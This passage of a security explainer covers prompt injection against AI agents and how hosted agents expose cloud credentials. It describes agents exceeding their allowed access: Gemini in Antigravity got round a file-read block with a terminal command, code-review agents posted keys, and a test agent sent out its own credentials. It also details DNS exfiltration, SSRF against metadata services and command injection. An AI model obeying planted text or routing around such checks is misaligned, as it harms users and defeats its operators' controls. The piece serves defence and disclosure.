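| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
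| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

With a one-sentence instruction in the system prompt not to carry out fixes, the rate at which models ran the planted command fell below 2% for seven of the eight. Llama still ran it in almost a third of trials. An agent with this instruction also no longer repairs anything.

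The hijack rate understates the effect on some models because it counts only exact matches to the planted command. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous ones in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the controls, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, which suggests that part of its problem was a tendency to act on any log.

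Shah's confidence intervals, such as 79.9% to 91.2% for Llama, are probably too narrow. Shah calculated them as if the 160 trials were independent, but there were only 32 different attacks, and repeats of the same attack could give similar results. Against GPT-4o, one attack failed all five times and another succeeded all five times. Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and vendors have released stronger models since, so the ranking of models matters less than the finding that ordinary-looking repair notes can work as attacks.

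Guardrails, the filters that cloud providers sell to catch such text, missed almost every attack. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks, one that contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Both detected the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting around them. AWS's guardrail does not inspect tool results at all, so Shah overstates his finding when he concludes that log formatting defeats the guardrails of all three major cloud providers. When he reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of safety guardrails.

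An attacker can also mislead an agent that only reads logs by planting text in them. In tests with GPT-4o mini, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that planted text affected summaries of security logs much more than classifications or recommended responses. Blunt orders to override earlier instructions did not work. Summaries may be more vulnerable because they are free text, while a classifier can choose only from a few labels.

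### Coding agents and the keys beside the code

Coding agents often meet all three conditions in ordinary use. They have access to private code and keys, read web pages and run commands that can reach the internet. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed how an attacker could use a web page to make Antigravity, Google's new agent-based code editor, steal a developer's AWS keys.

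In the demonstration, a developer asked Gemini, the editor's model, to follow an online guide to an Oracle product. Halfway down, the guide contained instructions in one-point type to use a tool that would supposedly help the developer understand the code. The tool did not exist, and its required input was code and credentials. Antigravity's default settings stopped Gemini from opening the file that held the credentials, because the developer had excluded it from the shared project. That block covered only the file-reading tool, so Gemini printed the file with a terminal command. It then put the credentials into a web address and had a browser agent open it. The browser could visit only approved sites, but Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it.

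PromptArmor used Antigravity's recommended settings, which let Gemini decide when to ask for approval. A developer watching the session might have stopped the attack, but the editor is designed for running several agents in the background. This attack required the browser feature, but PromptArmor found three others that did not. 0DIN, which researches AI vulnerabilities, demonstrated a version that leaked the key through an automatically loaded image.

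Google had already warned new users that data could leak. Willison notes that it listed such leaks as known issues, which it was working to fix and did not pay rewards for reporting. Some of the flaws predate Antigravity, which is based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that flaws its author had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present.

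In an automated code-review pipeline, strangers choose what the agent reads, whereas a developer using Antigravity chooses which guide to open. GitHub can start a program whenever someone reports an issue or proposes a change, and many projects now use an agent to sort the reports or review the changes. The agent runs on a temporary machine that may hold cloud keys and tokens for publishing the software. On a public project, outsiders can usually open an issue and everyone can read the replies, so an attacker can put instructions in an issue and collect the data from the agent's reply.

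SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes "Comment and Control", an attack that worked on review agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed it in April 2026. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that Anthropic's agent took instructions from the title of a proposed change and posted keys in a comment, Google's leaked a key through an issue comment, and GitHub's put tokens into a commit. The attacker needed no server to receive the stolen keys, because they appeared on GitHub. The security company Aikido has described the same pattern under the name PromptPwnd.

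Microsoft (2026) found a gap in Claude Code's GitHub pipeline that is almost the reverse of Antigravity's. Anthropic had isolated the terminal tool and removed secrets from its environment variables. But the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, whose environment variables still included the Anthropic API key, and Linux exposes those variables as a file. The injected text described the request as a compliance review and told the model to omit the first few characters of the key. This got past both the model's tendency to refuse to reveal keys and GitHub's scanner, which checks for known key formats. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in a version released by May 5.

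At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on the vendors' own repositories, which ran the default configurations. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single public issue was enough:

| Agent | What the researchers showed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Running their own code and stealing GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches and a catalogue number, CVE-2026-54316 |
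| Google's Gemini CLI | Getting around command restrictions and stealing credentials | Severity rating of 10 out of 10 and a new trust model for unattended use |
| OpenAI's Codex | Planting instructions in a file that later stages of the pipeline also read | Separate stages in its own repository and a warning about the file |

An attacker with a stolen publishing token could send altered software to everyone who uses the project. Microsoft advises maintainers to follow the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a pipeline never combines all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. The rule is similar to Willison's test but stricter, because it also counts changes that send no data out.

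### Malware that used the victim's own agents

Attackers have also used coding agents without planting text in anything the agents would read. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. Nx is downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, reports that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours.

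The attackers first exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub pipeline, using the title of a proposed change to extract the token for publishing Nx. When a developer installed one of the malicious versions, a script started automatically and looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it used the agent to search the machine for sensitive files. *CVE-2025-10894*, an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the malware posted the credentials it collected to GitHub under the victims' accounts. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials and about 20,000 leaked files, according to the security site BeyondMachines.

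Removing one of Willison's three conditions from the agent would not have prevented this theft, because the malware already ran under the developer's account and could read and send files itself. The agent made the search more flexible because it could work from a description of what to find, whereas a conventional script looks only in the places it lists. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this use of an agent to "living off the land", the practice of attacking with trusted programs already on the machine. The published totals do not show how much of the stolen data the agents found and how much the script collected directly.

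### Attacks outside the laboratory since mid-2026

EchoLeak, Antigravity and the attacks shown at Black Hat were demonstrations by researchers. Similar real thefts would be hard to count, because the victim may see no more than a broken image. Several incidents from the second half of 2026 involved real users or real attackers, but they differ in what they show.

In the most unusual case, the source was a cloud provider. In early December 2026, a developer found that queries made through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool were returning instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), agents were asked to supply the user's login name, e-mail address and public IP address, along with their own task, operating instructions and permitted tools. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such text, described it as a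 countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. The developer supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The responses came over a connection with a valid certificate, which proves where a text came from but not that an agent can safely follow it.

Other attackers put malicious code into the tools. On October 29, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the Cursor code editor's marketplace, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The same article describes an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied agent skills and later added code that steals credentials.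 One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, but a download does not prove that the code ran or that a credential left the machine.

*AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) covers what Spain's data protection agency calls the country's first data breach by an AI agent. The agent appears to have been the attacker's own, so the case is better evidence of how attackers use AI to steal data than of how assistants leak their users' data.

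Attackers are also trying to hijack other people's agents through planted text. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to do this. Microsoft had already seen attempts in public repositories by June. In one, instructions disguised as an ordinary feature request got a bot to add an invisible image tag to a project's documentation. If someone had merged the change, the page would have run code in visitors' browsers and stolen their session tokens. The target was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

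## How do cloud-hosted agents expose their own cloud credentials?

An attacker can steal a cloud-hosted agent's own credentials even if the owner has kept every password out of the agent's files and settings. Suppose a company runs an agent that analyses sales figures stored in S3, Amazon's file storage service. The company gives the agent an execution role with permission to read those figures.

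Any program on the machine can collect the role's credentials from the metadata service, including a script that the model writes. An instruction planted in a spreadsheet could lead the model to write such a script. An attacker only needs to get code to run on the machine or make the machine send a request.

The credentials are three strings (an identifier, a secret key and a token) that a program uses to sign its requests to AWS. AWS checks each request's signature, the credentials' expiry time and the role's permissions. By default it does not check which machine sent the request, so someone who copies the strings to a laptop can act as the agent until the credentials expire.

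Researchers at four security companies have obtained credentials this way from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the agent-hosting service that AWS opened to all customers in October 2025. AgentCore starts a small virtual machine for each session, with its own metadata service. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* identifies four parts of the service that work like this:

| Part of AgentCore | What runs in it | Execution role |
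|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The customer's own agent program | Required |
| Harness | An agent loop that AWS manages, built on Runtime | Required |
| Code Interpreter | Code that a user or a model submits | Optional |
| Browser | A web browser that an agent controls | Optional |

An interpreter or browser without a role has no credentials to steal, but it also has no access of its own to the customer's private data on AWS.

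### Server-side request forgery

Many web applications fetch addresses that users supply, for example to preview a linked page. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address that only the server can reach, and the server fetches it. If that address belongs to the metadata service and the application displays what it fetched, the attacker receives the credentials without running any code on the machine. This is another confused deputy problem, because the server uses its network access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

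Version 1 of AWS's metadata service answers a plain read request, the kind a browser sends when it opens a page. Version 2 requires a program to first send a different type of request to obtain a session token, and then include that token in a header of every read request. This stops a typical SSRF attack, because the attacker can choose the address but not the type of request or its headers. Version 2 does not stop code already running on the machine, which can complete both steps.

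Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, reported that AgentCore's metadata service did not require a session token. Unit 42, Hadad's research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this a regression because AWS's ordinary virtual machines usually default to version 2 of the service, which requires one. The omission mattered most in Runtime, which runs the developer's own program and is not meant to run code from outsiders. If that program had an SSRF flaw, anyone who found it could have taken the agent's credentials. Unit 42 concedes that the version makes little difference in Code Interpreter, which is designed to run submitted code.

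An attacker may not need an SSRF flaw to exploit an agent, because many agents have a tool that fetches whatever address the model chooses. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zenity Labs researchers built a simple AgentCore agent with a ready-made tool for web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to their server, and it did. A tool for running shell commands worked equally well. The attack required only access to the chat, but the researchers tested their own agent, so the experiment does not show how many public agents would have complied.

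AWS made version 2 the default for new agents on February 14, 2026, and Cornelißen writes that this has made Zenity's first step harder. The effect depends on the agent's tools. An agent can obtain the session token if it has a shell or a web tool that lets the model set the request type and headers, but not if it can only open pages.

The change also left some older set-ups unchanged. According to Unit 42, customers who had never used AgentCore before that date get only version 2 on everything they create. For existing customers, new agents use only version 2, but interpreters and browsers apparently still accept both versions by default. AWS gave owners of older agents a way to switch version 1 off, but they have to do it themselves.

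### Credentials inside a sandbox

Code Interpreter has three network settings. The public setting allows full internet access, the sandbox setting is meant to prevent it, and the third connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally described the sandbox as providing "complete isolation with no external access". A customer could reasonably conclude that hostile code in the sandbox might read the credentials but could not use them or send them out.

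Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* undermined the first half of that conclusion. Its researcher noticed that sandboxed code could list files in S3. Since the files were not on the machine, the code had to be sending signed requests, and so had access to the role's credentials. AWS rejected submitted code that openly referred to the metadata service, but the filter was easy to bypass.

Sonrai then copied the credentials to a computer outside AgentCore. A request to AWS's identity service, which the sandbox's network had blocked, now succeeded. The sandbox had restricted which services the code could contact, but it had not reduced the role's permissions. A company might attach a powerful role to an interpreter, believing that most of its permissions were unusable there, but anyone who stole the credentials could use all of them from outside the sandbox.

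The person in Sonrai's demonstration already had permission to submit code to the interpreter and read its output, so this is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access inside a company also gains the interpreter's access. An outsider who gets code into the interpreter through prompt injection still has to get the credentials out. If the agent does not display the output and the network is closed, the theft should fail.

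### How a name lookup carries data

Sandboxed code could not connect to outside machines, but it could still look up their addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses.

The program making a lookup sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the answer on its behalf. If the resolver does not already have the answer, it asks the name server responsible for example.com, which the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns example.com can have the sandboxed code look up a name under example.com that begins with a stolen password, and then read the password in the name server's log. This works even if the lookup returns no address or the sandbox would block a connection to that address, because the query itself delivers the data.

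Each part of a domain name can hold at most 63 characters, so longer data must be sent in pieces. BeyondTrust (2026) used up to 60 encoded characters per lookup, which hold 45 bytes. At that rate, sending 1,200 bytes of credentials takes 27 lookups. The attacker can also send data into the sandbox, because they control the numbers in their name server's replies and code in the sandbox can read those numbers as text.

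Unit 42 suspected a gap in the sandbox after finding that the metadata service supplied an address for uploading AWS's internal logs to S3. The machine could use that address only if it could look up S3's domain name. The researchers successfully looked up that name, then Google's, then one under their own domain that began with a dummy secret, which appeared in their log. They could therefore take the role's credentials from the metadata service and send them out of the sandbox in the same kind of lookup.

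BeyondTrust had already reported the channel to AWS in September 2025. When AWS asked for a full demonstration, BeyondTrust's researchers built a two-way connection that let them control the sandbox interactively. Using the interpreter's role, they listed the storage in their test account and copied out invented customer records and API keys. In their scenario, an attacker gives a chatbot a spreadsheet containing planted instructions, and the chatbot writes them into the code it submits to the interpreter. BeyondTrust gives no success rate for that step, which would depend on the model and the application. The sandbox was vulnerable regardless of whether that step succeeded, and hostile code could also arrive in one of the more than 270 third-party packages that came with the interpreter.

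AWS deployed a fix in November 2025 and withdrew it the same month. In December it decided to change its documentation instead, and explained publicly that sandboxed code needed name lookups to use S3. This is a good reason to allow lookups of Amazon's own names, but it does not explain why the sandbox also resolved other names. AWS closed the channel on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

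Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three network settings in AWS's Frankfurt region on April 26:

| Network setting | Outside names resolve | Connections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anywhere |
| Sandbox | No, only the AWS names he tried | S3, but none of the other destinations he tried |
| Private network | Yes | Only AWS services the customer has connected |

AWS closed the channel after Unit 42 published its article on April 7 and eleven days before Gebala's test. AWS had also reproduced the problem in the sandbox the previous September. These dates suggest a simpler explanation for his results than Gebala's own, which was that AWS had tightened the sandbox before the article or that Unit 42 had been describing the public setting. His results therefore support BeyondTrust's report of a fix, but they come from one account in one region and don't prove that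 AWS blocked every form of the technique everywhere.

Sandboxed code can still obtain the role's credentials and reach S3. Gebala points out that an attacker might use those credentials to write stolen data to their own S3 storage, if the role's permissions allow it. He did not test this, or whether sandboxed code could upload files using storage credentials supplied by the attacker. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork similarly used credentials supplied by the attacker, in that case a key to a service that the agent was allowed to contact.

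Gebala's result for the private network is more surprising, because AWS had recommended that setting to customers who wanted complete isolation. The network had no route to the internet, yet the interpreter could look up Google's address until Gebala added a DNS firewall, which blocks lookups of unapproved names. AWS recommends such a firewall, but a customer who moved from the sandbox to a private network in late April without adding one would probably have reopened the channel that AWS had just closed. Gebala showed that the channel was open but did not use it to send data to his own name server.

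### One permission

An attacker with some access to a company's AWS account can obtain an agent's credentials without going through the model. BeyondTrust found that a single permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, is enough to do this on Runtime and Harness. Anyone with it can run commands alongside the agent with full administrator rights and read the output, including the role's credentials. The agent's instructions and guardrails have no effect on these commands.

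A dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen login could use this route. They would also need to know which agent to target, and that agent must accept AWS identities, rather than a different kind of token, as proof of who is calling. Many people could hold the permission without realising it, because AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes it. AWS recommends withholding it from anyone who does not need to run commands directly.

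Someone with permission to create AgentCore resources and attach roles to them can set up a new agent, interpreter or browser with the most powerful role they are allowed to attach, then read that role's credentials. BeyondTrust considers this a common source of accidental privilege escalation, because companies often let people attach more roles than their work requires.

Version 2 of the metadata service cannot prevent attacks like BeyondTrust's on Browser. An ordinary web page cannot obtain the session token, because browsers restrict the requests that one site can send to another. Browser, however, is designed for software outside the machine to control it, and that software can change a request before it leaves the browser. The researchers used this control to get the token, request the credentials with it, and display them as a web page.

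### A package name

In September 2026, BeyondTrust published an attack that could begin with the name of a software package. AWS's Python software kit for AgentCore has a function that installs packages in the interpreter's sandbox. The function inserted the package name into a line of text and passed that line to the machine's shell, the program that runs typed commands. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, found that a specially written name could contain another command, which the shell would run.

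This is command injection, which is similar to prompt injection but older. In command injection, a program runs data as a command. A shell, unlike a language model, has a way to mark text as data, but AWS did not use it until its second fix. According to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026), the original function rejected names containing certain characters, but the list was incomplete. In April, AWS replaced the list with a rule about what a valid name looks like, and Garcia found a name that satisfied the rule and still contained a command. The version released in July passes each name to the shell as plain text.

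AWS announced the original flaw in June (*CVE-2026-12530*, 2026) and the flaw in the repair in July (*CVE-2026-16796*, 2026). It rated both 7.3 out of 10 on the older of two severity scales and 8.4 on the newer one. In the July bulletin, AWS tells developers who cannot upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. Neither bulletin mentions credentials, because their exposure depends on how the customer has set up the interpreter. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for this exposure: an attacker can influence the package name, the developer uses a vulnerable version of the kit, and the interpreter has an execution role.

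The flaw gives an attacker little extra where an agent already submits whatever code the model writes, because that code can request the credentials directly. It mattered more in cautious designs, where the developer had good reason to think that outsiders could not run commands in the sandbox. For example, the developer might have written all the code in advance and let users choose only which packages to install, or might have let the agent install the packages listed in a stranger's project.

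BeyondTrust has also found a command injection flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that could let an attacker steal users' GitHub access tokens, rather than credentials for the agent's own cloud identity.

### What AWS fixed and what it calls expected

The researchers' reports overlapped, and AWS was handling several of them at once:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that name lookups leave the sandbox |
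| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix for the lookups |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports its findings |
| December 23 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| December 25 | Zenity reports that an agent can fetch its own credentials |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports that the default execution role is too broad |
| February 14 | AWS makes version 2 of the metadata service the default for new agents |
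| March 16 | BeyondTrust publishes its DNS research |
| April 7 | Unit 42 publishes |
| April 12 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| April 15 | AWS closes the DNS channel |
| July | AWS releases the second repair for package names |
| Between June 22 and September 29 | AWS narrows the default role |
| October 8 | Zenity publishes |

AWS treated the package-name flaws as defects in its software and gave them catalogue numbers, but it has not accepted that code reading its own machine's credentials is a vulnerability. It told Sonrai that this was expected behaviour and that, under its shared responsibility model, customers must configure execution roles properly and avoid excessive permissions. In October 2026 a spokesperson similarly called what Zenity had reported "expected and documented behavior".

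This position is defensible. A program needs credentials to sign a request to S3, and AWS's ordinary virtual machines have supplied them this way for years. BeyondTrust confirmed that the commands injected in its package-name attack stayed inside the interpreter's isolated virtual machine. It also accepts that someone who steals a role's credentials can do only what the role's permissions allow.

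But customers could take on this responsibility only if they knew about it. AWS responded to Sonrai's report by publishing its warning that any code in the machine can read the credentials. The warning applies to every network setting, but AWS's promise of complete isolation had encouraged customers to assume the opposite. Unit 42 writes that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters powerful roles they would never have given to one with internet access, though it offers no figures. AWS was also inconsistent about the DNS channel. It said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", but it had rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and it later fixed it. The documentation now describes the sandbox's external network access as limited.

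The shared-responsibility argument is weakest where AWS chose the permissions. Unit 42 notes that AWS's starter toolkit automatically creates an execution role when a developer deploys an agent, and BeyondTrust found that this default role could read every S3 storage bucket in the customer's account. Zenity told AWS that AgentCore's default role was too broad, and found its permissions unchanged more than five months later. By September 29, 2026, AWS had removed several of those permissions, including permission to call the customer's other agents.

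## How far does a leaked cloud identity reach?

A thief with an agent's cloud credentials can do whatever the agent's identity has permission to do. AWS records permissions in policies, which are lists of statements that each allow or deny certain actions on certain resources. An action is an operation, such as reading a file, and a resource is what the operation acts on, such as an S3 bucket, which holds files. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows.

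A role also has a trust policy, which controls who can take on the role. A hosted agent's role normally trusts only the hosting service. This doesn't stop someone from using stolen credentials, because AWS checks the trust policy only when it issues credentials.

A statement can name one resource, or it can use an asterisk as a wildcard that stands for any name. Suppose the company with the sales agent has to choose between two roles. Each has a single statement, which looks like this without the prefix that AWS puts before every resource name:

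```
Role A:   allow   s3:GetObject   on   sales-figures/*
Role B:   allow   s3:GetObject   on   */*
```

The action `s3:GetObject` reads a file. Both statements contain a wildcard, but Role A's covers only the files inside one bucket. If the account has 40 buckets with 500,000 files, and 2,000 of those files are sales figures, the roles compare as follows:

| | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets a thief can read from | 1 | 40 |
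| Files a thief can read | 2,000 (0.4%) | 500,000 (100%) |
| Payroll bucket that the company creates next month | Out of reach | Readable |
| Database backup that contains a password | Out of reach | Readable, and the password may open the database |

The agent produces the same sales reports with either role, so ordinary use won't reveal that Role B is too broad. Even though the credentials expire, a thief copying 100 megabytes a second could take about two terabytes in six hours. A bucket's own policy may still deny access to the role, and the thief must either know a file's name or have a separate permission to list names.

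Google Cloud customers keep their resources in projects. Google's predefined roles each grant a set of related permissions across a whole project, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. Such a grant can have the same effect as Role B, even though it contains no asterisk.

### Why automatically created roles are broad

On August 12, AWS (2026) released role manager, a feature that creates roles automatically when customers set up certain services. AWS explains that it cannot know what a customer's own code will call, so role manager attaches PowerUserAccess to roles for services that will run such code. This policy gives access to AWS services but not to the management of identities, organisations or account settings. Agents are an extreme case of this problem because they may write new code for each request, and then even their developers cannot list every call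 in advance.

Roles also tend to become broader over time. If a role has too few permissions, the program fails and the developer adds the missing one. Extra permissions cause no error, so no failure prompts the developer to remove them. An agent's role has to cover its most demanding task, even when a user asks a simple question. On AgentCore, the execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and AWS notes that the runtime's settings cannot narrow them for a single request.

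Some roles are broad even when AWS knows what they need to reach. AWS's example of a routine task is a rule in EventBridge, its service for passing events between programs, that sends messages to a queue. The customer has already chosen the queue when AWS creates the role, so AWS could limit the role to that queue. But AWS's *Overview of role templates* lists the same "PowerUser" template for EventBridge as for Lambda, the service that runs customers' code, presumably because one template is easier to maintain than many.

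Role manager is off by default in most accounts. It is on in accounts opened through AWS's new sign-up process, and AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager* states that customers cannot turn it off in those accounts until they activate advanced features. AWS advises customers to disable it and narrow the roles before putting a system into production. AgentCore also attaches a role automatically where role manager is on, according to AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*. AWS's directory of templates has no entry for AgentCore, so it is unclear how broad that role is.

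### "Agent God Mode"

AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program for deploying agents. In April 2026, Unit 42 called the permissions that the toolkit gave new agents "Agent God Mode". Along with each agent's execution role, the toolkit created a memory store for the agent's conversations and a repository for its container image (a packaged copy of the agent's program and files). The role's policy used wildcards instead of naming that store and repository, so each agent could also access other agents' resources in the same account.

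| What the role could use anywhere in the account | What this offers someone who controls one agent | What Unit 42 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | Source code and settings of other agents and unrelated software | Downloaded another agent's image |
| Memory stores | Other agents' conversations, to read or alter | Found the identifier needed to open another agent's store |
| Code interpreters | A chance to run code under an interpreter's own role, which may be more powerful | The permission in the policy |
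| Agent runtimes | A way to send requests to more privileged agents | The permission in the policy |

The permissions were more dangerous in combination. An attacker needs a memory store's identifier to open it, and the identifier is hard to guess. Unit 42 found one in a configuration file inside the image it had downloaded, so access to images removed the main obstacle to reading the memory. Unit 42 describes reading or altering the stored conversations as the attacker's next step.

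In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reports that Mitigant, a company that sells simulated attacks, tested all four routes. Mitigant created an attacking agent with the toolkit's role and a victim agent in the same account. A single request to the victim's memory returned its conversation history, including API credentials and customer-support exchanges. The attacker also planted an instruction in that memory that would affect the victim's later sessions, and the whole attack took less than a minute.

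The victim existed only for the test, so no real customer lost data. The test also started with the attacker already in control of an agent, so it confirms how far the role reached but doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to gain that control. Torkura adds that the interpreter route gives an attacker more power only if the account contains an interpreter with a more capable role.

AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. AWS now recommends a different program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects, but in spring 2026 it gave the same warning about the policies that this program creates.

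As of December 2026, the sample execution role in AWS's documentation has no wildcard access to memory stores or interpreters, but it still lets an agent download any container image in the account's repositories in the chosen region. The toolkit's guide, *Runtime Permissions*, includes the same broad permission, along with a version limited to one repository in its advice for production. A developer who copies the broad version gets a working agent and may never need to read the narrower one.

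### "Double Agents"

Researchers examined Google's hosting service for AI agents when it was called Vertex AI Agent Engine. Google's current documentation calls it Agent Runtime. By default, AI agents there run under a "service agent", Google's term for an account that it creates and manages so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project.

For Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which appeared in March 2026, researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. They then used those credentials outside the agent to see what they could reach, both in their own project and in Google's:

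| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Storage buckets in the customer's project | Read access to all of them |
| Google's private repositories of container images | The researchers listed their contents and downloaded images that ordinary customer accounts could not open |
| The Google-managed project that hosted the agent | The researchers read deployment files, which named internal Google projects and buckets |
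| A restricted Google bucket named in those files | Google's permissions blocked access |
| Changes to Google's production images | Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from making them |
| The organisation's Gmail, Calendar and Drive | The token's scope could cover them, but the account lacked permission by default |

The first result matters most to customers because an agent whose job involves one bucket could read every other bucket in the project, as with Role B. Access to Google's side was only partial. The images contained Google's proprietary code, which could help an attacker look for further flaws. The hosting project was dedicated to that one deployment, so reading its files did not mean reading another customer's.

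A Workspace request has to pass two separate checks. The token's scope limits which Google services it can be used with, and the account's permissions determine what it can do there. Google had set a very broad scope that customers could not edit, so only the account's lack of permissions kept the agent out of mail and documents. Unit 42, which did not read anyone's mail, calls this a latent risk.

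Unit 42 also found that Google stored the agent's code in a Python pickle file, which can run hidden code when a program loads it. An attacker who altered that file might take over the agent, but the researchers did not test this.

The researchers wrote and deployed the malicious agent themselves, so their work shows what the service agent could do, but an outsider would first need another way in. Unit 42 suggests that a developer might let an attacker in by deploying a stranger's ready-made agent that contains hostile code.

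In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Its main advice was to "bring your own service account", which means replacing the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs.

Google now recommends a newer option, a separate identity for each agent. With its default roles, an agent can write logs, call models and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that Google also ties the credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so a copy fails elsewhere. This would have stopped the researchers from using copied credentials on their own computer. Hostile code running inside the agent's environment could presumably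 still use them. Customers have to choose this identity when they create the agent. If they choose nothing, the agent still gets the shared service agent.

### Small permissions with a long reach

Unit 42's researchers already had permission to deploy an agent. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had examined in January how little access an insider would need to reach the same service agent. In *Double Agent*, they report two routes from limited permissions to a service agent's credentials.

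The first begins with permission to update an existing agent. Shparaga and Hasson hid remote-control code in a currency-conversion tool and uploaded it as an update. When someone asked the agent a question that triggered the tool, the researchers gained control of the machine, where they could get the service agent's credentials. An update normally requires a storage bucket to hold the new code, but Google accepted a public bucket from any account, so the attacker needed no storage permission in the victim's project. The service agent's role, however, could read the project's buckets, as well as agents' chat sessions and memories.

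The second route began with read-only access and went through Ray on Vertex AI, a service that runs large computing jobs across a group of machines. In Google's console, people with the Vertex AI Viewer role saw a link that opened a command line on the main machine, with full administrator rights. From there, the researchers could take the credentials of a different service agent. That account's role allowed it to issue tokens for other accounts, but the stolen token's scope blocked this. The scope did allow reading and writing in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

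Shparaga and Hasson conclude that a "viewer" could change a company's data. They base this on the token's scope and the role's permissions, and do not describe testing it. Google told them that both services were "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

An edit permission can also have a long reach when the credentials behind it are weak. In Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots, developers can add blocks of Python code to a chatbot's playbook, which sets out how it handles a conversation. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how permission to edit the playbooks of one chatbot could affect others in the same project:

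1. Google ran the code blocks of every chatbot in a project in one shared environment.
2. Code in that environment could overwrite the file that ran all the code blocks.
3. An attacker could use one chatbot's code block to install an altered version of this file.
4. The altered file then ran whenever any of these chatbots executed a code block. It could send the conversation to the attacker or make the chatbot ask a user to log in again, and so collect the password.

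Varonis, a data-security company, tested this in its own Google Cloud environment. Only chatbots with code blocks were affected. The shared environment could also send data anywhere on the internet, even when the customer had used Google's VPC Service Controls to keep data inside a protected perimeter. Its metadata service gave out credentials, but they belonged to a Google-managed account with few permissions. The attacker's reach came from the shared environment, so an audit of that account alone would have suggested little danger.

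The Hacker News (2026) points out that because the attack requires an edit permission, the realistic attacker is a malicious insider or someone who has compromised a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that customers did not need to take any action. The repair itself required none, but Varonis writes that it and Google recommend checking old playbook changes for signs of an intrusion.

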